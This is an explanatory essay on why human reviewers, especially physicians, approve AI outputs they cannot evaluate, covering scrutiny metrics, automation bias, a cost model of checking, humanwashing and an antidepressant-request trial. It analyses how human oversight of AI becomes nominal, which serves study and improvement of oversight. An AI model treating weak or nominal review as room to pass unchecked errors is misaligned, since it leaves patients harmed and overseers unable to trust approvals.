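# When expert reviewers approve AI outputs they cannot evaluate

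## What a human checkpoint does and how to tell when it is nominal

A human checkpoint is a step at which an AI system's output cannot take effect until a person, called the gatekeeper or reviewer, approves it. Regulators in many fields rely on such checkpoints. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. In health care, *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-loss fields, observes that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinize what they approve, regardless of volume. Whether they can, and under what conditions, is an empirical question.

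In an invented case, a family doctor has four minutes before the next patient to review a treatment plan that an AI system drafted for a woman with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that specialists usually manage. The plan names a drug, a dose and a schedule of blood tests, and it reads well. But the dose is too high for her kidney function, which a laboratory result elsewhere in the record shows. The doctor can sign the plan, edit it or send it back.

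Google has tested this arrangement. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed patient actors by text without giving medical advice, then drafted a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and next steps. An experienced primary care physician read the draft alongside the transcript, edited it, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Across 60 scenarios, the physicians accepted 93.3% of the AI's messages, some of them after edits. Independent physicians also rated the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits did not improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of scenarios (the same figure by coincidence), and they reduced it in 21.7%. The patients were simulated and the workflow was new to the reviewers, so the study probably understates what physicians can do. Still,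 it raises the question of how much anyone can infer about the physicians' review from a 93.3% acceptance rate.

### What approval is for

The most obvious purpose of a checkpoint is to catch errors, such as the wrong dose in the arthritis plan. A reviewer can also add context that the system lacks. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, describes the provider in the room as someone who presumably knows the patient and the local health system. For example, the family doctor may know that the woman cannot travel for frequent blood tests, which would make even a medically correct plan unworkable.

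A checkpoint also settles who answers for harm. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy in which the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, wrote that the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI." A signature is enough to assign that responsibility. If the family doctor signs without reading, the doctor is just as responsible as after an hour of study, but the wrong dose goes uncorrected.

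Critics of human oversight have emphasized this gap. *Flow-by-Flow* uses researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without having meaningful control over it. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* applies a similar argument to AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a written note. Clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully produce, and an omission or a shift of emphasis is hard to spot in a note that otherwise reads correctly. Toro-Tobon goes further and argues that clinician review is moving responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. If so, a developer can benefit from the review even when it catches no errors.

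### Measuring scrutiny

Three rates describe what a reviewer does:

- The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer lets through.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects.
- The false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects or spoils, for instance by editing a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one.

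A simple measure of scrutiny is the detection rate minus the false-rejection rate, which statisticians call Youden's index when they use it to judge diagnostic tests. A perfect reviewer scores 1. The subtraction prevents a reviewer from scoring well by rejecting everything, since both rates would then be 1 and the score would be 0. A checkpoint is nominal when the score is 0 or below, because the reviewer rejects wrong outputs no more often than right ones.

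Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 50 outputs, and 40 of those are wrong. Reviewer B also rejects 50, but picks them at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs among those rejected | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Detection rate | 0.80 | about 0.05 |
| False-rejection rate | about 0.01 | about 0.05 |
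| Scrutiny | about 0.79 | about 0 |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 10 | 47 or 48 |

Both reviewers approve 95% of outputs, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether a review is real or nominal. Reviewer B rejects 5% of outputs, and 5% of outputs are wrong, so B would look well calibrated to a manager who compared only those two figures.

An approval rate can show that review is failing once someone has measured how often the system errs. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, a reviewer who approves 99% of the outputs rejects only 10 and so catches at most 10 of the errors, a detection rate of no more than 0.20. In the extreme case, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing, even if the process document says otherwise.

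The Google study illustrates how little can be learned from the approval rate, which was identical for two sets of drafts that differed a good deal in quality. Physicians reviewed drafts by the AI and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing which came from the AI, and accepted 93.3% of each. Yet an automated grader found the correct condition at the top of the list in 81.7% of the AI's cases and only 63.3% of the human group's. These figures do not yield a detection rate, because physicians could fix a message before accepting it and a message can recommend sensible next steps even when its leading diagnosis is wrong.

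False rejections deserve as much attention as misses, especially as AI systems improve. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to them on complex medical reasoning tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. The physicians were solving cases, not approving drafts, so the trial does not measure false rejection, but it does suggest that people can fail to use a better answer that is available to them.

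A positive scrutiny score also does not prove that a checkpoint is worth having. If only 5 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewer A, working at the same rates, would catch 4 errors and reject about 10 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does, but the score gives a fatal dose and a trivial slip the same weight.

Ordinary records rarely show which outputs were wrong. One remedy is to insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the work and see whether reviewers catch them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the catch rate over time and periodically testing whether reviewers can find such errors without the machine's help. The number of seeded errors needs to be reasonably large, because with 50 of them, a measured detection rate of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. The seeded errors also need to resemble the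 system's real mistakes, since a reviewer who catches crude errors may still miss plausible ones.

### How a checkpoint becomes nominal

A family doctor might sign a faulty arthritis treatment plan because the doctor cannot judge it, has no time to judge it, or stands to lose by refusing it. The signature looks the same in each case, but a remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

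**The reviewer cannot judge the output.** A doctor who does not know how kidney function limits a drug's dose will not find a dosing error by rereading the treatment plan. Ashoo, a physician, divides verifying an AI answer into three checks: that its sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the system interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the particular patient. Following a citation is easy, but the rest of the checking requires much of the expertise the reviewer would have needed to write the answer.

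*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, turns this into a general objection. With a narrow tool, the human only decides whether an output makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose system automates the analysis itself, so verifying its output means repeating the work it was supposed to save. The paper concludes that it is incoherent to expect both the full productivity gain and meaningful oversight. That seems too strong as a general rule, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A doctor with a dosing table can compare a dose with a kidney test faster than they could write a treatment plan. The objection is stronger where no such shortcut exists, as when a system summarizes a long case file and a reviewer can find omissions only by reading the file.

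**The reviewer has too little time.** A reviewer needs time and effort to find out whether an output is right. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the capacity to review it, and that generative AI makes this likely because output can grow easily while review capacity grows slowly. In the Google study, overseeing the AI took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study, so the same hours would cover roughly 1.7 times as many patients. To handle ten times as many in those hours, a clinic would have to cut each review to a fraction of the time those physicians used. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026) counts time pressure among the reasons human review in health care often shrinks to cursory approval.

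**The reviewer loses by refusing.** Saying no can bring the reviewer conflict, delay, demands for explanation or career risk. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor is competent to judge the nodule, but overriding the tool means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the doctor may also be liable for a delayed diagnosis. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary procedure, but the doctor bears little of that burden.

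These problems can make each other worse. A reviewer who weighs the effort of checking and the trouble of refusing against the small chance that any given output is wrong may have good personal reasons to approve it without looking.

Recent proposals for better oversight largely restate these problems as requirements. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control, and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection to judge independently. A medical commentary summarized in Duke Health's *Comment* lists knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and to carry on safely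 when the system is unavailable. These lists are reasoned proposals and do not establish how much each condition raises the detection rate.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who can judge an output may follow the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or to miss a problem the machine did not flag (an omission error). The concept comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots of highly computerized cockpits and described automated cues as a shortcut that replaces a vigilant search for information.

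*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave wrong directives on 6 others. The aided students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges and map were always accurate. Yet they missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives, a detection rate of about 0.35.

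Students in the experiment performed better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events against 84 without it, so an average score would have hidden the new errors. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore achieve little. The students were novices at a task with nothing at stake, but Skitka also mentions a parallel NASA study in which automation bias remained a problem for pilots, even though they worked in two-person crews.

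AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality research, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly when those systems seldom fail, so clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors that occur.

### Why much of the evidence comes from medicine

Doctors were gatekeepers long before AI. Patients need a clinician's approval for most drugs, tests and referrals, and senior physicians in some settings co-sign what junior colleagues propose. Doctors also work under pressures that can make a checkpoint nominal, including short visits, insistent requests and fear of lawsuits. Researchers now test doctors with faulty AI advice more often than they test any other reviewers. In one 2026 study cited by Ashoo, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information from a model.

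Researchers have studied the problem in different ways. Some send standardized patients, actors trained to present the same case to many doctors, to ask for a particular drug. Because the case stays constant, this isolates the effect of the request. Others test clinicians' decisions with vignettes, which are written or filmed cases. The experimenter knows the right answer, so vignettes can yield detection and false-rejection rates, but participants face no real patients or consequences. Prescribing records cover millions of real decisions and can show whether approvals rise late in a shift, but they seldom reveal which prescriptions were wrong.

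Surveys and mock-jury experiments examine the consequences of refusing an AI output. They are relevant to defensive prescribing, in which doctors prescribe or order care mainly to protect themselves from a complaint or lawsuit. Intervention trials test whether changing the conditions of review changes the results. Some test cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first.

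The older studies concern pressure from patients, not software, so they can show how a gatekeeper responds to time limits or blame but not how often one would catch a model's mistakes. The newer AI studies are more relevant but often weaker in design. Sánchez, who alone selected the studies for the review, finds that randomized trials support the benefits of AI in tasks such as detecting cancers on mammograms. The review finds that the evidence that reliance on AI impairs clinicians comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is.

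## Theory: why an expert may approve without checking

A reviewer who knows the subject and has time to check may still gain nothing by checking. Suppose the family doctor in the arthritis example can either check each AI-drafted treatment plan or sign it unread, and measures the downsides of each choice in minutes of work.

### The reviewer's choice

Five quantities affect the decision:

- **e** is the AI's error rate.
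- **d** is the chance that a check finds an error when there is one.
- **L** is the reviewer's own loss if a wrong output passes, averaged over the many cases that nobody traces back to the reviewer.
- **r** is the refusal cost.
- **c** is the checking cost.

A doctor who signs unread loses L whenever the plan is wrong, so the expected loss is e × L. A doctor who checks always pays c. If the plan is wrong and the check reveals it, the doctor pays r instead of L. If the check misses the error, the doctor loses L anyway. Comparing the two expected losses, checking pays only if

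e × d × (L − r) > c

Suppose the AI gets 2% of plans wrong, and a five-minute check finds half of those errors. Sending a plan back costs the doctor 30 minutes, and a wrong plan that passes costs the doctor 600 minutes on average. The expected saving from a check is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 570, or 5.7 minutes, which narrowly exceeds the five minutes it takes. Small changes reverse the result:

| | Expected saving (minutes) | Checking cost (minutes) | Does checking pay? |
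|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5.7 | 5 | Yes |
| Error rate falls to 1% | 2.85 | 5 | No |
| Chance of finding an error falls to 25% | 2.85 | 5 | No |
| Refusal cost rises to 200 minutes | 4 | 5 | No |

The model leaves out false alarms and professional conscience. If checking also led the doctor to send back 5% of the correct plans, at 30 minutes each, it would take about 1.5 minutes more per plan and would no longer benefit the doctor. But conscience can make a doctor check even when it brings no personal benefit. The model is therefore better at predicting which changes will weaken review than what a particular doctor will do.

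Experiments offer some support for this way of thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explaining the AI's answer reduced how often people accepted wrong answers when the maze was hard, but not when it was easy. The explanations helped in hard mazes because checking them was much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow or when a correct answer earned more money. These results support the roles of c and L, but the experiments did not test r, since participants had nobody to answer to if they rejected the AI's advice.

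Reviewers rarely know e, so they act on a guess. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models this as a loop in which people's beliefs about an AI determine whether they use it unchecked, verify it or work alone, and the outcomes then change their beliefs. A doctor who stops checking will see fewer of the AI's mistakes, so an overly favorable belief can last a long time. But overestimating an aid does not fully explain why people follow it without checking. The students in Skitka's flight experiment underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives.

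### Why a more accurate AI can weaken review

With the other values unchanged, checking is no longer worthwhile for the doctor once the AI's error rate falls below about 1.75%. At an error rate of 2%, 20 of every 1,000 plans are wrong. The doctor catches 10 of them, and the other 10 reach patients. If a better AI gets only 15 wrong, the doctor stops checking and all 15 reach patients.

Economists have studied versions of this problem. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a model by Susan Athey and colleagues in which a better AI can leave a firm worse off because employees put in less effort. More recently, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described a "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, as AI improves, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises so sharply that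 an organization may rationally prefer a less reliable system, or none.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, a worker reviews an AI's answers, and the employer can see whether the final answers are correct but not how hard the worker tried. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the payment needed to sustain any level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. This holds even if the employer checks only a random sample of the answers and pays for the correct ones. Nonlinear schemes, such as a bonus that depends on the worker's overall accuracy, may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as p approaches zero.

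In the doctor's case, the penalty L needed to make checking worthwhile also rises as errors become rarer. L must exceed 530 minutes at an error rate of 2%, and 5,030 minutes, or about 84 hours, at 0.2%.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a fixed share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The reward for effort then depends on the number of planted errors and the size of the bonus, so it does not disappear as the AI improves. If 2% of the doctor's plans contained planted errors, and missing one had the same consequences for the doctor as missing a real error, checking would be worth the effort even if the AI had almost stopped making mistakes.

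The proof assumes that workers choose their effort rationally and know the AI's error rate. In practice, attention may also decline for reasons that pay cannot fix. *Flow-by-Flow* points to evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which would mean that d falls along with e. The paper also notes that growth in volume can outweigh gains in accuracy. For example, if the number of outputs triples while the error rate among approvals halves, harmful approvals rise by half.

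Reviewers benefit from knowing where an AI is likely to fail. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 plans, but 8 of them fall among 100 plans for patients with kidney disease. Checking all 1,000 plans would take more time than it would be expected to save, but checking only those 100 would be well worth the time, with an expected saving of about 23 minutes per plan. This is why the Wharton article recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable.

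### The reviewer's loss and the patient's harm

Harm to the patient affects the doctor's calculation only through L. Suppose a wrong arthritis plan harms the patient as much as 6,000 minutes of illness would. Even at an error rate of 1%, a five-minute check would prevent about 30 minutes of harm on average, so it is worthwhile for the patient. The doctor stands to lose only 600 minutes, so the same check saves the doctor an average of 2.85 minutes and is not worth the five minutes it takes.

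The gap is widest when r is larger than L. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, overriding a false cancer flag is worse for the doctor than accepting it. Learning that the AI is wrong would only make the doctor's position more awkward, so by this calculation even a perfect check that took no time or effort would have no value to the doctor.

An obvious response is to raise L. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that this has worked in law, where attorneys check AI-written briefs because courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations. Lawyers can look up a citation, so the penalty gives them a reason to do something they are able to do. The paper also argues that physicians still review AI-written clinical documents because patient safety is at stake. This is less convincing, because the patient's stake is not the physician's and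 because physicians could keep reviewing documents without catching the errors. Mock-jury studies have examined how much legal risk a doctor runs by approving or overriding an AI.

Approving without checking is sometimes reasonable, however. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging people's reliance on AI by its outcome from judging it by their strategy. Someone who accepts a wrong answer has made a mistake judged by outcome, but their strategy may have been sensible if the AI usually does better than they would. If the AI's errors are rare and mild enough, a check may not be worth the doctor's time, even counting the harm to patients. It would then be more honest to remove the approval step than to keep collecting signatures from doctors who don't check.

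### When checking cannot find the error

If d is near zero, a larger penalty will not help, and more time will help only if the doctor can use it to raise d, for example by consulting a specialist. Suppose the doctor has only a 1% chance of spotting a wrong dose and the error rate is 2%. A five-minute check would be worthwhile only if L exceeded 25,000 minutes, and the doctor would still miss 99 of every 100 errors. A penalty that large might well lead the doctor to reject every AI plan or stop reviewing them.

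Reviewers can also put effort into the wrong kind of check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident in their reviews but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that would have exposed the problem. What reviewers can catch also depends on what they are shown. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of its execution. In a trial described in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), physicians classifying heart sounds did not reliably override an AI even when its accuracy had dropped to zero.

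### The verification dilemma

The check in the arthritis example takes only five minutes because a kidney test and a dosing table are enough to expose the error. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that many uses of general-purpose AI cannot be checked this quickly. For example, to find a mistake in an AI's summary of a long investigation, a police analyst must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the AI was redundant, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the AI was supposed to save.

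Reviewers who cannot evaluate an AI output cannot rely on the quality of its writing instead. Good reasoning in a colleague's summary is some evidence of a good conclusion, but an AI system can produce a fluent justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, makes a similar case about lawyers. The hypothesis, as set out in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), is that any gain in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater burden of verification. A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the paper offers no new empirical evidence. It adds that lawyers use AI to save time on particular parts of a file, which can be worthwhile even if AI is a poor choice for legal research.

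The dilemma arises only when checking an answer takes about as much effort as producing it. Confirming that a route leads out of a maze is easier than finding one, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof with little effort from the reader. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments found no benefit from AI explanations partly because they used tasks such as reading comprehension, in which following the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question.

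The dilemma also arises only if verification has to be complete. If writing an arthritis plan takes 30 minutes, checking an AI-written plan for five minutes saves 25 minutes, even if the check catches only half of the wrong plans. This may not be safe enough, but it is coherent to want some of the time saved and some of the protection.

Still, checking AI outputs is becoming more expensive relative to producing them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that early AI products clustered around chatbots and images because people can judge those outputs with almost no effort. As AI takes on longer tasks, checking increasingly requires scarce experts, and it predicts that some checks will become uneconomic even where they remain possible. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that a better AI lets one person produce many more plausible documents,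 but someone still has to verify each one.

A single answer may contain parts that are cheap to check and parts that are not. In the arthritis case, the three checks that Ashoo distinguishes might look like this:

- **The source.** The doctor opens the cited guideline and confirms that it recommends the drug at that dose. This takes a minute or two.
- **The interpretation.** The doctor reads the underlying trial and finds that it excluded people with poor kidney function. This takes longer, and the doctor needs to know that exclusions matter.
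- **The conclusion.** The doctor weighs the evidence against this woman's test results, other drugs and circumstances. This comes close to writing the plan again.

A doctor who checks only the citations will catch invented references but miss a real guideline applied to the wrong patient. Following the links can therefore give the doctor a false sense of diligence. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians find errors in an AI's synthesis when every citation is accurate.

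### Bainbridge and Green

Concern about this kind of review long predates generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control and people watched for faults. Bainbridge observed that companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer makes decisions because human judgment is inadequate, since the operator then has no good basis for deciding which decisions to accept.

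Bainbridge also explained why d may fall over time. Skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who only monitors a machine gradually becomes an inexperienced one. When little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot pay attention to it for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at dealing with failure.

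The proposal to plant errors is in tension with Bainbridge, who warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting the system. In the model's terms, planted errors might help reviewers catch more errors but also lead them to reject more correct outputs. A program that plants errors should therefore measure both effects.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) applied these concerns to public policy by examining 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining it. Green concluded that all three approaches assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, and that most research contradicts this assumption. Some policy guidance treats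 frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that review is not meaningful, but a reviewer could reduce agreement by rejecting outputs at random.

Green's examples show that reviewers can trust an algorithm too much or too little. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a risk-scoring tool.

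Green argues that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself. This is plausible for a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can look up the answer at the time, but less plausible for a drug dose. Green also mentions agencies that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and suggests studying whether these requirements help. They might discourage careless overrides, but they also raise r, so they could discourage justified ones too.

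Green also argues that policies relying on human oversight can reassure the public about a flawed algorithm while shifting responsibility from the agency leaders and vendors who chose it to frontline staff. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

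### Humanwashing

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default answer in US public-sector AI policy, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" now often makes an AI system sound safe without specifying what the person does. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental friendliness.

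The law can encourage this. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organization may avoid obligations by adding a person to the process. Companies also have a commercial motive. *The illusion of human-first companies* (2026), a blog post, argues that a reputation for human involvement brings trust and higher prices, and that claiming such involvement costs almost nothing if nobody verifies it. A company whose claim goes unverified benefits from the checkpoint whether d is high or zero, so it has little reason to pay for more time or better tools for its reviewers.

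These arguments about incentives do not establish how common humanwashing is. Wilson and colleagues usefully suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports it. They cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people and improve it when the AI was not. As AI improves, adding a reviewer may therefore do harm by rejecting correct outputs, as well as failing to catch errors.

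### From patient requests to AI outputs

A doctor also faces a version of the reviewer's choice whenever a patient asks for a particular drug. The quantities in the model have counterparts in both situations:

| | A patient asks for a drug | An AI system drafts a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | Share of requests that are unsuitable | Share of drafts that are wrong |
| Chance of finding an error (d) | Depends on questioning and examining the patient | Depends on comparing the draft with the record |
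| Reviewer's loss (L) | Blame or guilt if the drug does harm | Blame or guilt if the plan does harm |
| Refusal cost (r) | A disappointed patient and a longer visit | Rewriting, documentation and delay |
| Checking cost (c) | Time with the patient | Time with the draft and the record |

The analogy makes experiments with standardized patients relevant to AI review, but it may fail in several places.

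A patient whose request is refused can take offense, argue, complain or find another doctor, whereas rejecting an AI's draft offends nobody unless the patient has already seen it. Studies of patient requests may therefore overstate the social pressure to accept an AI's draft. But a doctor can refuse a drug request by not prescribing the drug, while a doctor who rejects a draft plan usually has to write a new one.

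A doctor can also examine a patient and ask why she wants the drug, and may learn that she does need it or is worried about something else. The doctor cannot do this with a draft. The physicians in the Google study, for example, had to request a follow-up consultation to learn anything beyond the transcript. A doctor can ask the AI system to explain its draft, but the explanation may be no more reliable than the draft.

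A patient presses a doctor for one particular drug, whereas an employer that bought an AI system to save time presses doctors to approve many drafts quickly. Learning to refuse patients tactfully may reduce r for drug requests, but it will not help a doctor whose schedule allows two minutes per draft.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, often ask that same user to approve their actions. The user then both wants the task done and is responsible for stopping it if necessary.

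## Experiments with patients who ask for a specific drug

Researchers can survey doctors about how often they give way to patients, but doctors may not know what they would have done if a patient had not asked for a drug. Researchers can measure the effect of a request by randomly varying what otherwise identical patients ask for.

### The antidepressant trial

*Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues, 2005) reports such a trial with 152 family physicians and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. Drug companies in the United States may advertise prescription drugs to the public, and the researchers tested what happens when a patient who has seen an advertisement asks for the drug.

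Eighteen actors, all middle-aged white women, made 298 unannounced visits. Each doctor had agreed to see two actors several months apart, but did not know when they would come or that some would ask for medication. According to the full article, reprinted in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The Impact of Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising on Seniors' Health* (2006), the actors had false names, insurance cards and working phone numbers to keep the visits secret, and they carried hidden recorders in their purses.

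In half of the visits, the actor portrayed a 48-year-old woman with major depression who had felt low for a month, had lost interest in her usual activities and woke early in the morning. In the other half, she portrayed a 45-year-old woman with adjustment disorder, a temporary reaction to a stressful event. This patient had recently accepted a voluntary layoff, felt tired and stressed, and had trouble falling asleep three or four nights a week.

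About a third of the patients with each condition said they had seen a television advertisement for Paxil, a heavily promoted antidepressant, and asked whether it might help. Another third mentioned a television program about depression and asked whether "a medicine" might help. The rest asked for nothing, and no doctor heard the same kind of request twice.

| | Asked for Paxil | Asked for a medicine | No request |
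|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression: received an antidepressant | 53% | 76% | 31% |
| Adjustment disorder: received an antidepressant | 55% | 39% | 10% |
| Major depression: received minimally acceptable care | 90% | 98% | 56% |

The second row, for adjustment disorder, tests whether doctors act as gatekeepers. With major depression, a doctor could approve a request for an antidepressant without checking and still be right, because antidepressants are a recommended treatment. In NIH's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005), Kravitz said that no evidence supported antidepressants for adjustment disorder, especially when the symptoms were mild, recent and clearly caused by an event. The drugs can also cause sexual side effects and may increase the risk of suicidal behavior, so a careful doctor would probably have waited. When the patient asked for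 nothing, only 5 of 51 doctors prescribed an antidepressant, compared with 27 of 49 when the patient asked for Paxil.

After the researchers adjusted for factors including the city and the doctor's sex and specialty, a request for Paxil multiplied the odds of a prescription by about 13 in adjustment disorder and by 2.7 in major depression. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 42, but the difference between the conditions was statistically significant. General requests multiplied the odds by similar amounts in both conditions, about 6 and 8.

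### How requests improved care

Requests also made undertreatment less likely. The researchers counted the initial care of a depressed patient as minimally acceptable if the doctor prescribed an antidepressant, referred her to a mental health professional or asked her to return within two weeks. Nearly half of the depressed patients who made no request received none of these, compared with 2% of those who asked for a medicine.

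Much of this improvement came from referrals, which the patients had not requested. Doctors referred 19% of depressed patients who asked for nothing, 45% of those who asked for Paxil and 54% of those who asked for a medicine without naming one. They referred about a third of patients with adjustment disorder, whatever the patient said. Requests therefore seem to have made doctors both more willing to prescribe and more likely to take depression seriously. Training doctors to resist requests could reduce unnecessary prescribing but worsen care for depressed patients.

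### Did the doctors filter the requests?

The trial's results allow a rough calculation of scrutiny, although the trial was not designed to measure it. The calculation assumes that an antidepressant is right for major depression and wrong for adjustment disorder, and it treats each request as an output awaiting approval. Among patients who made a request, the detection rate is the share of those with adjustment disorder who did not get an antidepressant, and the false-rejection rate is the share of those with major depression who did not get one.

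| | Asked for Paxil | Asked for a medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 54% | 58% |
| Detection rate | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False-rejection rate | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scrutiny | −0.02 | 0.37 |

When patients asked for Paxil, doctors prescribed antidepressants about as often for adjustment disorder as for major depression. When patients asked for medication without naming a drug, doctors distinguished between the two conditions fairly well, although the overall prescribing rate was almost the same as for Paxil requests.

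Each scrutiny score has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The calculation is also somewhat unfair to the doctors, because Kravitz and colleagues described antidepressants for adjustment disorder as at the margin of appropriateness rather than wrong, and because many of the depressed patients who left without a prescription had a referral or an early follow-up appointment instead. Even so, when patients asked for Paxil, the doctors matched the drug to the condition about as well as a coin toss would have.

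Lack of knowledge does not explain the difference between the two columns. The researchers assigned the requests at random, so the doctors who heard about Paxil should have been about as skilled, on average, as those who heard a general request. But the trial did not test whether each doctor could distinguish the two conditions, so when a doctor prescribed for adjustment disorder, the researchers could not tell whether the doctor had misjudged the patient or judged her correctly and given in to her request.

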